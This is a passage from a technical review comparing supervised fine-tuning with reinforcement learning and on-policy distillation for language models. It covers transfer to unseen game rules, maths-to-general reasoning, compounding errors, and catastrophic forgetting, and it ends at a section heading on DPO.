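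They also changed how the tasks looked while keeping the rules the same. After training on black suits, the model played with red ones. RL raised its success rate from 23.6% to 41.2%, and SFT lowered it to 13.7%. After training on routes in New York, the model navigated in cities around the world. RL raised the share of completed routes from 16.7% to 77.8%, and SFT lowered it to 11.1%. This benchmark has only 18 routes, so the model completed eleven more routes after RL and one fewer after SFT.

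### Unequal practice

SFT trained on single best answers that went straight from the prompt to the formula, while RL trained with a verifier, a program that checked each formula, reported an error and let the model try again, up to five times in the card game. The tests also allowed retries. When Chu and colleagues varied the number of attempts at equal computation, RL's gain under the new card rule was 0.48 points with one attempt, 2.99 with five and 5.99 with ten. RL hardly transferred with a single attempt, so much of its advantage on the cards seems to have come from learning to correct an answer.

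They tested one remedy for this imbalance by running SFT on recorded attempts that included errors and the verifier's messages. Performance under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that SFT itself, not its data, causes memorisation. The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the recorded attempts still used only one card rule.

The card prompt may also be flawed. The new-rule prompt in the paper's appendix gives the face cards new values, but its later description of the output format still counts them as 10. If the experiment used this wording, the contradiction may have lowered both methods' card scores.

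### The warm start that RL needed

When Chu and colleagues skipped the SFT stage in the card game and trained with RL alone, no run improved. Without SFT, the model wrote long, rambling answers, and in one case started a Python program to search for the formula. The verifier could find no formula to score, so RL had nothing to reinforce.

Too much SFT was also a problem. RL could not restore the lost ability when the starting model was so overfitted that it got less than 1% of navigation steps right under the new rule, probably because the model almost never produced a relative direction to reinforce. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, likewise describes the benefit of SFT before RL as conditional. It cites evidence from later work that early SFT checkpoints make better starting points than later ones, even when the later ones score higher.

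### The same puzzles with renamed moves

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card experiment and added the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 card hands and on 3,981 Sokoban moves from a search program. In the Sokoban training data, the moves are always "up", "down", "left" and "right". The test prompt renames them, for example to 1, 2, 3 and 4, but the puzzle stays the same.

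After SFT on answers alone, Qwen solved 98% of the Sokoban puzzles and Llama 92%, but neither solved any once the moves were renamed. To find out why, Lin and colleagues built "fake environments", where the prompt tells the model to answer with 1, 2, 3 or 4 but the scorer accepts only the original words for the moves. A model can therefore score only by ignoring the prompt. Qwen scored 93% and Llama 90%, so both could still solve the puzzles but answered in the vocabulary of their training data.

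This makes sense because instructions that are identical in every training example carry no information about which answer is right, so the model can lower its loss without using them. Lin and colleagues therefore varied the instructions. In Sokoban, they used random words to name the four moves in each training example and explained what each word meant. In the card game, they gave the face cards several sets of values, such as 8 for all three, or 7, 8 and 9.

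They also tried SFT on written reasoning, in which the model works towards its answer before giving it. The table shows Qwen's success rates in per cent, averaged where a column covers several tests.

| Training | Sokoban as trained | Sokoban, renamed moves | Sokoban, harder puzzles | Cards as trained | Cards, faces worth 5 or 7 | Cards, faces worth 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 39 | 61 | 24 | 6 |
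| SFT, varied prompts | 91 | 88 | 32 | 78 | 71 | 7 |
| SFT, written reasoning | 100 | 58 | 46 | 95 | 90 | 86 |
| SFT, both | 100 | 98 | 57 | 96 | 93 | 89 |
| RL after a short warm start | 90 | 67 | 27 | 93 | 84 | 80 |

Varied prompts almost closed the gap on renamed moves, and success in the fake environment fell to zero. Varied prompts did not improve results on harder puzzles with larger grids or a second box.

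The last column shows the card test that Chu and colleagues used. Varied prompts barely helped on it, raising Qwen from 6% to 7% and Llama from 0% to 6%. Both models adapted well when the face cards were worth 5 or 7, so they could read a new rule, but they lacked a way to calculate with 11, 12 and 13. Written reasoning raised Qwen to 86%, probably because it let the model try combinations before choosing one. Lin and colleagues write that varied prompts resolve the failures in the original experiment, but in their own card game results, most of the improvement came from reasoning.

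The same two problems may explain some of the Playschool results. Li's model may have broken the rules of unfamiliar games because it had learned to treat instructions as fixed. Winning Wordle transcripts also often leave out the search, as answer-only card examples do.

### How fair the retest was to RL

The best SFT recipe beat RL in every column of the table, but the comparison favours SFT in some ways. The final model was trained without RL, but the reasoning in its training data came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on each task. They sampled 16 answers per problem from that model and kept the correct ones.

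The reported results include no RL run with varied prompts. Under fixed prompts, the comparison between RL and SFT on reasoning is mixed. RL is ahead on renamed Sokoban moves, 67% to 58%, but behind on the card tests. The RL baseline was also weak in places. With Llama, it solved only 43% of the Sokoban puzzles it had trained on, and it was rewarded there for matching the search program's next move, not for finishing the puzzle. On five-card hands, where RL with Llama did learn the basic game, it reached 37%, compared with 23% for the best SFT recipe.

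For each method, they reported the checkpoint with the best average across the tests, including those with changed rules. A developer facing a truly unseen task couldn't choose a checkpoint this way. This selection probably overstates how well methods do when their performance peaks early and then collapses, as it did with answer-only SFT.

Variety helps RL as well. *Code2Logic* (Tong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train image-reading models to answer single questions about pictures of games, without playing them. Four models gained between 1.16 and 3.82 points on games they hadn't trained on. In a separate test with about 5,000 training questions, spreading them over 20 games transferred better than using 4 or 10. The paper also reports, without figures, that SFT on written reasoning did not transfer satisfactorily. A program filled in templates to produce the reasoning texts and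 a language model paraphrased them, so training on just any written reasoning may not be enough for transfer.

### From maths to other subjects

Changing a card's value is a fairly mild kind of novelty. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained models only on maths and tested them on other subjects. They started from Qwen3-14B-Base, which had no post-training, and used about 47,000 maths examples. They trained one copy by SFT on correct solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B, and another by GRPO with a reward for the right final answer.

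| Average score | Maths | Other reasoning | Tasks with little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores behind that average give 51.0.)

SFT transferred to other reasoning tasks, such as science questions and planning, though less than RL did. The two differ most strikingly in the last column, which covers tasks such as instruction following and conversational questions, where SFT's scores fell. Some of that drop may not reflect a loss of ability. On HaluEval, which asks the model to say yes or no to whether a text contains made-up content, the SFT copy scored 2.3%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the scorer probably failed to find an answer in much of the model's output.

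Training time matters too. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same base model and solutions from the same teacher, and found similarly weak transfer after one pass through the data. When they continued for eight passes, scores on several unrelated tests fell at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's. On the instruction-following test IFEval, their model rose from 64.2 to 68.9, whereas Huan and colleagues' SFT model had dropped from 69.2 to 42.3. The answers from Ren and colleagues' model became very long early in training and shorter later, which suggests that it copied the length of the reasoning before it learned how to use the reasoning.

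The content of the solutions mattered less than one might expect. Training on reasoning about Countdown, a toy arithmetic game much like GeneralPoints, raised the same model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 44.1 to 53.0. Training on NuminaMath, a set of real maths problems with poorer solutions, lowered it from 44.1 to 38.4. Transfer also depended on the model, as the Countdown data added only 1.9 points to the science score of the smaller Qwen3-8B-Base.

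Ren and colleagues did not run RL, so their results show that SFT can transfer but not that it matches RL. The models also became more likely to answer harmful requests after training on long reasoning.

### Giving SFT as much data as RL

In RL, the model usually makes several attempts at each problem, while in SFT it is often shown a single answer. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested how much of RL's advantage comes from this difference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 maths problems and measured its average score on twelve general reasoning tests, including science, planning and Chinese-language exams. None of the tests involves interaction.

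GRPO, with eight attempts per problem, raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8. For SFT, Hou and colleagues collected solutions from the larger Qwen3-14B and from their RL-trained copy of Qwen2.5-7B. In the first comparison, SFT used one correct solution for each problem that the source model could solve. Both sets of solutions brought SFT roughly level with RL in maths, but on general reasoning SFT scored only 34.9 with the larger model's solutions and 38.7 with the RL-trained copy's. It reached 40.1 with a mixture in which 70% of the solutions came from the RL-trained copy.

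They then increased the number of solutions in steps. Matching the number of correct attempts during RL took 39,623 samples and brought SFT close to RL. Matching all attempts, right and wrong, took about 138,000 and closed the gap:

| Source of the SFT data | One correct solution per problem | About 138,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained copy of the same model | 38.7 | 43.7 |

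A mixture with 90% from the RL-trained copy and 10% from Qwen3-14B scored highest, at 44.4. Its 0.6-point lead over RL is about one standard error, and that error excludes variation between training runs, which Hou and colleagues did not measure. They also picked this mixture as the best of several on the same tests. With a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half and scored 42.6, compared with 42.5 for RL. It is therefore safer to say that the best mixtures were as good as RL than that they were better.

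More computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. When Hou and colleagues trained repeatedly on fewer samples, with roughly the same total computation, the general-reasoning average was lower. This seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues, who found that eight passes over 2,500 examples beat one pass over 20,000. However, Hou's large dataset contains about eight different attempts at each problem, so a single pass already revisits each one several times. Both results would make sense if models benefit from revisiting a problem, and benefit more when the solution is different each time.

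### Learning from wrong answers

About 98,600 of the 138,000 samples ended in a wrong answer, and SFT trained on them as if they were right, which surprisingly didn't hurt. Hou and colleagues had two language models grade the steps in a sample of these failed attempts. One judged the reasoning at least mostly correct in 82% of cases, and the other in 91%. Replacing about 10,000 wrong attempts with additional correct ones made no real difference to the score, which was 43.4.

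Another explanation is that SFT was copying the RL-trained model as a whole. Given enough samples of a model's output, imitation should reproduce its behaviour, including the habits that help on other subjects, which are also present in the wrong answers. If so, the experiment shows that SFT can copy a policy that generalises, but not that SFT could have found one.

The general-reasoning average also depends heavily on a few tests, with four of the twelve accounting for nearly 90% of RL's gain. One is MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options and guessing should earn about 10%. The untrained model scored 9.2, the RL model 45.7, and the model trained by SFT on single solutions from Qwen3-14B 1.1. A score so far below guessing suggests that the SFT model often failed to give an answer in a form the scorer could read. MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+ account for about 70% of the gap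 between that SFT model and RL. Some of RL's apparent advantage in reasoning may therefore come from better formatting, as with the small models in the Playschool Challenge.

### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues think larger datasets help because they contain more ways of solving problems. They had a language model label the methods in each solution, such as modular arithmetic, generating functions or proof by contradiction, and found 138 in total. A few methods are very common and many are rare. The data from the RL-trained copy covered 101 methods with one solution per problem and 132 with eight. The attempts made during RL covered 137.

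Part of that increase is automatic. A method counts as covered if it appears at least 100 times, so a dataset eight times as large will cover more methods even if their proportions stay the same. A second, more informative experiment compared a model trained with SFT on solutions that used only common methods with one trained on the usual mixture. On MMLU-Pro, the model trained only on common methods used rare ones 455 times, 40 of them in correct answers. The other model used them 550 times, 108 of them in correct answers. Rare methods in the training data thus affected how the model worked, though the comparison doesn't include overall accuracy.

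They support the idea with a mathematical analysis of a very small neural network. Each question has $K$ correct answers, and each answer goes with its own clue in the prompt. Training prompts mix the clues, while a test prompt contains only one. SFT learns each answer according to its frequency $p$ in the training data. In this model,

- if $p \ge 1/\log K$, the error of SFT on that answer shrinks in proportion to $1/K^3$;
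- if $p \le 1/K$, SFT gives the right answer with a probability of at most one half;
- RL's error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^3$ for every answer, because all correct answers earn the same reward.

The analysis captures a real difference between the losses. SFT favours whatever is common in the data, while a reward for correctness doesn't depend on which method produced the answer. But the analysis supports large datasets less than Hou and colleagues suggest. The frequencies for a question add up to 1, so at most $\log K$ of its answers can reach the first threshold, which is four answers when $K = 100$. Adding more data with the same proportions doesn't change this. The analysis also assumes that RL uses the exact average reward over all possible answers, whereas a real model can learn a rare method from reward only if it tries it.

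### How much of the gap comes from the data

The failure to follow new instructions comes mainly from the data. In Sokoban, SFT on varied prompts removed nearly all of this failure without any reward signal. The method still matters when the prompts are fixed, because RL kept much more of the ability to follow renamed moves than answer-only SFT did. Some of that advantage must come from the written reasoning in RL's warm start, and some may come from RL changing the model less. Developers who use SFT on dialogue games could reword the rules and rename the moves in the training transcripts as an easy precaution.

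On general reasoning, the gap between RL and SFT on single solutions from Qwen3-14B was 8.9 points. Switching to solutions from the RL-trained copy closed 3.8 points of the gap, and then adding more samples closed another 5.0. In the opposite order, adding samples closed 1.8 points and switching the source closed 7.0. The gap therefore can't be divided into separate contributions from source and sample count, because extra samples helped much more when they came from the RL-trained copy than when they came from Qwen3-14B, a different, larger model.

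Changing the SFT data can thus close almost all of the measured gap. But in both experiments where SFT caught up with RL, that data came from a model trained with RL. SFT's loss doesn't seem to prevent a model from learning behaviour that transfers. RL adds a way to find that behaviour, which other models can then copy. For example, Llama learned Sokoban far better from the reasoning of an RL-trained Qwen model than from its own RL.

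SFT on 138,000 attempts from the base model before RL, or on the attempts RL produced along the way, could separate the two contributions further, but Hou and colleagues tried neither. If SFT on the base model's own attempts also reached 43.7, RL would contribute little beyond the sampling. The evidence from games is not encouraging, since Li's 4B model got worse after SFT on its own winning dialogues, but that dataset was small and there was no matching RL run. None of these experiments matches the number of attempts in a multi-turn game.

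## Training on the model's own outputs: errors and forgetting

In Hou and colleagues' experiments, SFT caught up with RL only when at least half of its data came from an RL-trained copy of the same model. Two older arguments favour training a model on its own outputs. A model trained only on a better player's games may not recover from its own mistakes, and one trained to reproduce text unlike its own may lose skills it already had. These arguments need separate tests because the first concerns how well the model plays and the second how much it forgets. Nearly all the evidence compares SFT with online RL or with newer forms of imitation, and only one experiment includes an offline preference method.

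### How one mistake leads to others

The argument about mistakes is older than large language models. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a learner that copies an expert, for example at steering a car in a racing game. Suppose it picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert meets. If its actions had no effect on what came next, it would make about $\epsilon T$ mistakes over $T$ steps. But in a game, a mistake can lead to a position that never occurs in the expert's games, where the training data give no reason to expect a low error rate. In the worst case the learner keeps making mistakes until the end, and the expected number of mistakes can grow as fast as $T^2\epsilon$.

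Take a model with a 2% error rate per turn in a game of 20 turns. If it never recovers from a mistake, it is off course at turn $t$ whenever it has made at least one mistake by then, which has a probability of $1-0.98^t$. The expected number of turns off course is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{20}\left(1-0.98^t\right)\approx 3.7$$

Suppose two models play a 20-turn game, and each has a 2% chance per turn of making its first mistake. One model gets every turn wrong after that mistake, and averages 3.7 wrong turns per game. The other recovers at once and still has a 2% chance of a mistake on each later turn, so it averages 20 × 0.02 = 0.4. Both models get through 67% of games without a mistake, so the whole difference comes from what happens after the first one. Over 40 turns, the averages are 12.8 and 0.8.

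Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner plays, the expert labels each position the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken there, and the learner trains on all the labels collected so far. After several rounds, the data cover the positions that the learner's mistakes lead to. The extra loss is then roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in positions the learner reaches and $u$ is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

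The size of $u$ depends on the game. In Wordle, a good player can still win after wasting one of six guesses, but a six-letter guess ends the game. Many failures in the Playschool Challenge were game-ending errors like this, and for those, online imitation has no special advantage under this argument.

Strictly, the argument applies to new positions in a familiar game, not new games. But a model will usually make more mistakes in a game it hasn't trained on, so there are more errors to compound. At an error rate of 10%, the model that never recovers spends 12.1 of 20 turns off course, compared with 2 for the one that recovers at once.

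### When copying the expert is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reply that plain imitation is better than this analysis suggests. The older bounds count wrong actions, whereas SFT minimises the negative log probability of the expert's actions. Summed over an episode, that loss measures how probable the learner makes the expert's entire sequence of actions, so lowering it limits how often whole episodes diverge. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same position, the learner's shortfall in expected reward is at most on the order of

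$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the range of the total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose between and $n$ is the number of expert episodes. The length of the game doesn't appear. A longer game has more turns at which to go wrong, but each recorded episode also supplies more examples.

This doesn't contradict the earlier result, which takes the error rate per turn as given. Foster and colleagues analyze how many episodes the learner needs, and they allow the error rate to fall as episodes get longer. They also show that online imitation can't improve on this in general without further assumptions. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. The results for language generation were similar but less clear.

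In dialogue games, a language model uses the same weights at every turn, as the bound requires, and scoring each game as a win or loss keeps $R$ at 1. However, the learner must also be able to represent the expert's policy exactly, and a 2-billion-parameter model may not be able to represent that of a much larger one. There is also no single consistent expert when the transcripts come from many models that sample their replies. For experts that act partly at random, the shortfall can again grow with the square of the game's length if rewards accumulate turn by turn, although Foster and colleagues find a way to avoid this when mistakes are recoverable. The guarantee also covers only the environment that the expert demonstrated.

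### Letting the expert take over

Whether errors compound in practice therefore has to be tested, and long software tasks are a good way to test it. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained models to fix bugs in real codebases, which can take up to 80 turns. They found that the student's episodes drifted further from the expert's as the task went on.

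Their remedy is to let the student start and hand over to the expert at a random point in the first 30 turns. If the final fix passes the tests, the student trains only on the expert's part of the episode. In one example, the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns, then the expert took over and solved the problem. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bug-fixing tasks, training on these corrections gave relative improvements of 14% for a 7B model and 13% for a 32B model over imitating complete expert episodes. The 32B model's lead over published work is less certain, because it solved 40.0% of the tasks, while a comparable model trained by plain imitation solved 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it but 40.2% in its developers' own report.

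They also tried SFT on the student's own successful episodes, which could make the model significantly worse. Student models tend to fall into loops, such as reading one file after another for dozens of turns, and an episode can contain a loop and still end in a correct fix. This may partly explain why Li's 4B model in the Playschool Challenge got worse after training on its own wins. The benefit seems to come from a better player's response to the student's mistakes, which is missing when the student plays alone.

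*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) tests DAgger more directly. At each turn, either the student or a 30B teacher is chosen at random to act, and the teacher is chosen less often as training proceeds. The teacher labels every turn, regardless of which model acted, and the student learns from the labels with the ordinary SFT loss. On SWE-bench Verified, an 8B student reached 29.8% and a 4B student 27.3%, beating SFT, GRPO and on-policy distillation. On-policy distillation was the strongest of these alternatives, at 26.2% and 23.4%. On 100 held-out tasks from the training collection, the 8B student led by only three tasks and the 4B student by one.

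The comparison with SFT supports the compounding-error argument fairly directly, because the teacher and the loss are the same and the main difference is which positions the student sees. The comparison with GRPO is weaker, because GRPO trained on 293 tasks chosen for moderate difficulty, while DAgger could draw on 2,338. The paper calls SWE-bench Verified out-of-domain, but it involves the same kind of work with the same tools, so the shift is much smaller than the one from Wordle to Blackjack.

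DAgger also relies on the teacher being right at every turn. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) argues that teacher models make mistakes, and that many of an agent's actions can be judged right or wrong only later. It proposes finding the first error in the student's episode and concentrating training there.

### Learning one task and losing others

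The second reason to expect worse transfer from SFT is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses existing abilities while learning something new. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3B model on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. They then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, programming and instruction following. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so the objective did not explicitly penalise moving away from the starting model.

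A lightly trained model forgets less but also learns less, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method could reach. As RL improved performance on the new task, scores on old tasks stayed almost flat. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only with a loss of old skills, which was most severe after maths training. A lower benchmark score can come from a changed answer format rather than a lost skill, so the researchers also compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a similarity scale where 1 means unchanged, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56.

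They looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on prompts from the new task. Their main evidence came from a toy problem in which a small network learned to label handwritten digits as even or odd and could forget how to classify pictures of clothing. There, KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2=0.96$), while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In language models, KL accounted for 71%.

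The toy problem also shows why RL might move less. Any even digit counts as a correct answer for an even image, so many different policies are perfect. Suppose that for some image the network gives "4" a probability of 0.6, "0" a probability of 0.1 and odd digits the remaining 0.3. Sampling from the network and keeping only the correct answers yields "4" 86% of the time and "0" 14% of the time. A human annotator might instead label every even image "0". Both targets are fully accurate, but their KL divergences from the network's original output are

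$$\log\frac{1}{0.7}\approx 0.36 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{1}{0.1}\approx 2.30$$

No other fully accurate target is closer to the original policy than the first. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, repeated updates of this kind lead to the fully accurate policy closest to the original. Real neural networks don't strictly meet those conditions. The proof uses the KL from the trained policy to the original, while the KL in the opposite direction predicted forgetting best, but in the toy problem the two predicted forgetting almost equally well.

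If forgetting depends on distance, SFT should forget as little as RL when its labels are close enough. This held in the toy problem, where SFT on the closest fully accurate labels, found by calculation, forgot even less than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off, much as it matched RL's reasoning scores in Hou and colleagues' experiments.

### Own outputs or negative examples?

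The gap could come from GRPO's use of the model's own outputs or from its use of bad answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two on the chemistry questions with four methods:

| | Learns only from correct answers | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Text from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |
| Model's own current outputs | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |

REINFORCE is a simple RL method that, with these rewards, amounts to SFT on fresh correct answers from the current model. It forgot about as little as GRPO, while SimPO, a relative of DPO, behaved like SFT. These results suggest that the difference in forgetting comes from the source of the data rather than the negative examples, and that preference training on fixed pairs doesn't protect old skills by itself. However, they cover only one task, and the SimPO result may not hold for DPO because SimPO has no reference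 model.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with four models from two families. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) or the arithmetic game Countdown, then measured the average loss in score across the other tasks, a maths test and two safety tests. SFT used correct answers from a 70B model. The table gives changes in percentage points for the two larger models. A negative loss is a small improvement.

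| Model and training task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

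Some of the drops in performance after SFT look too large to be a gradual weakening of skills. After SFT on Countdown, an arithmetic game, Llama's win rate against GPT-4 in ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to 0%, whereas after RL it was 42.0%. The SFT model probably responded to conversational prompts as if they were Countdown problems.

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference to forgetting, except for Llama models trained on instructions. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE also kept forgetting low in most cases, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Models sometimes learned much less with REINFORCE, so they may have forgotten little because they had hardly changed. On Countdown, for example, Llama gained 7.5 points with REINFORCE and 60.4 with GRPO.

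Forgetting also depended on when the model generated its training data. SFT on correct answers that the model had produced before training still caused severe forgetting. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. This takes far less compute than RL, which samples new answers at every step.

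In their results, KL was a weaker predictor of forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, tasks and methods. GRPO on Countdown moved the small Llama model by a KL of 70.6 without lowering its scores on other tasks, while SFT on the small Qwen model's own earlier answers about general knowledge moved that model by only 3.0 and lowered its scores on other tasks by 14 points. KL seems more useful for comparing methods on one task than for comparing tasks.

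### Forward and reverse KL

Chen and colleagues explain the difference between the methods through another use of KL, as a distance to the policy that training aims for, which they write as $\pi^*$. KL isn't symmetric, and Lambert identifies the key difference between its two directions as which distribution supplies the samples:

$$\text{forward: } \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\right] \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right]$$

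SFT minimises the forward KL divergence, which heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to anything in the target data. RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL divergence to $\pi^*$, the best policy from the DPO derivation, which is the starting model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. This penalises outputs that are unlikely under $\pi^*$, but adds no direct penalty for good answers the model never produces.

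Chen and colleagues simulated both objectives with bell curves and found that which one forgets less depends on whether the model has one curve or several. When a single curve had to move from an old task to a new one, the forward version (SFT) forgot slightly less, losing 0.64 of its overlap with the old task compared with 0.70 for the reverse version (RL). This fits the usual view that RL should forget more because it can abandon one kind of answer for another, while SFT has to spread its probability widely. When the model had separate curves for old and new behaviour, the reverse version moved the new curve and left the old one largely unchanged, while the forward version lost 0.12 of the overlap. A language model has many kinds of behaviour, so the second case is probably more realistic. Even there, the reverse version began to forget when the new task was far from anything the model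 already did, and online RL on real agent tasks can also make a model lose skills.

### The same teacher, with different writers

Comparisons between SFT and RL still change both the data and the training signal. On-policy distillation offers a cleaner test, because the student can imitate the same teacher on either its own text or the teacher's. It also gives the student more information than RL does. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a student answers "21" to an arithmetic problem. RL indicates only that the answer is wrong, whereas a teacher that scores every token can show where the reasoning went wrong.

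In self-distillation, the teacher is the student with extra information in its prompt. Some versions show the teacher a correct solution, while others show it feedback such as error messages (*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, 2026). Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues used demonstrations in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). Their 7B model chose the right tool call in 42% of cases without help and in 100% with a suitable demonstration in its prompt. The prompted model also stayed closer to the original (KL of 0.68) than a model trained by SFT on the demonstrations did (1.26). During training, the student answered without the demonstration and moved its token probabilities towards those of the prompted copy.

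This method beat SFT on three new skills and, unlike SFT, caused no significant loss of old ones. When a model learned the three skills in sequence, it kept the earlier ones with self-distillation, but with SFT it lost each skill as it moved on to the next. In another experiment, the model learned about natural disasters that had happened after its pretraining ended. It scored 89% on direct questions after self-distillation and 80% after SFT. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, it scored 98% and 80%. This is some evidence that self-distillation generalises better, though only from one kind of question to another about the same facts.

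Another tool-use experiment trained the student to imitate the prompted teacher on text the teacher had written. This worked better than SFT on the original demonstrations but worse than the on-policy version, so a good teacher explained only part of the on-policy version's gain over SFT. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result in programming, with a teacher that sees feedback. SFT on the teacher's successful answers taught the student less than on-policy self-distillation did and caused more forgetting.

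Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, give the strongest reason to doubt that on-policy data is what prevents forgetting. They distilled 8B teachers into 1B students on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, and separately varied which model generated the training text, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. At the lower learning rate, scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, and at the higher rate they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, regardless of which model generated the text. With forward KL, the lower rate barely reduced accuracy on the new task.

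This conflicts with the earlier studies less than it appears to. In RL, many policies can perform well, and sampling from the model helps determine which one it learns, tending to favor one close to the starting model. In distillation, the teacher is already the target, so whether the student or the teacher writes the training text has much less effect on the final policy. If forgetting depends on how far the model moves from its starting point, training on either kind of text should cause about the same amount of forgetting. The closest-label experiment in *RL's Razor* is consistent with this explanation, as is the success of SFT on an RL-trained model's outputs.

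The learning rate can't explain all the differences in forgetting, however. Chen and colleagues list one rate for each model, and at that rate SFT caused far more forgetting than GRPO. Lowering the rate for SFT on the model's own earlier answers reduced forgetting, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy, even with more training. The students in the distillation study may have avoided this trade-off because they learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, not just the token in the text. The self-distillation results are harder to reconcile. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues chose each baseline's settings by its score on the new task, which may have favoured higher learning rates and so caused more forgetting under SFT than necessary.

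On-policy distillation can also fail. With a 3B model, self-distillation did worse than SFT because the model couldn't make good enough use of the demonstrations, though it beat SFT by four points at 7B and seven at 14B. It took about four times as long as SFT and struggled to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons in writing. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that when the teacher is a separate model, the two need compatible ways of thinking, and the teacher must offer abilities the student hasn't already met in training. In long tasks, a weak student may fail so early that the teacher can only comment on positions that are already hopeless. Li, Qiang and colleagues therefore let the teacher take many of the early turns.

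### Keeping a skill is not gaining one

Most of the forgetting experiments measure whether a model can still do what it could do before training. In Chen and colleagues' table, GRPO's effect on other tasks ranges from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 0.5, so it preserves existing abilities very well but produces almost no transfer. A method that left the model unchanged would do equally well on this measure.

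Whether training preserves a model's existing abilities can still decide a comparison on unseen tasks. In the Playschool Challenge, all seven entries built on the larger models would have scored higher on the hidden out-of-domain games if training had not changed their performance on those games.

There is less evidence that on-policy data helps a model gain skills. Piskorz and colleagues found one clear case. They trained student models on Countdown puzzles with three numbers and tested them on puzzles with four. Students trained on their own text scored 10 to 15% higher than those trained on the teacher's text, with both forward and reverse KL. This advantage didn't reliably last through further RL on four-number puzzles. The best students after RL had learned from the teacher's text, even though they scored near zero when RL began. Training on the student's own text also gave better results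 in a single run on longer maths problems. The students had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved several turns, where compounding errors should matter most.

The bug-fixing experiments do cover many turns, and the trained models did better on new problems of a familiar kind. But the experiments include no results on the models' other skills or on environments with different rules and goals. A direct test for dialogue games would train one student on its own games with corrections from a stronger model, train another with SFT on the stronger model's complete games, and score both on games that neither had trained on.

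## Offline preference pairs: where DPO transfers and where it fails

DPO's training loss can keep falling while the model becomes less likely to give the preferred response, which cannot happen with SFT. Even so, in two experiments with interactive agents, models trained with SFT and then DPO improved on tasks outside their training data. Neither experiment includes a strong online RL run, so they don't show whether RL would do better.

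### How both responses can become less likely

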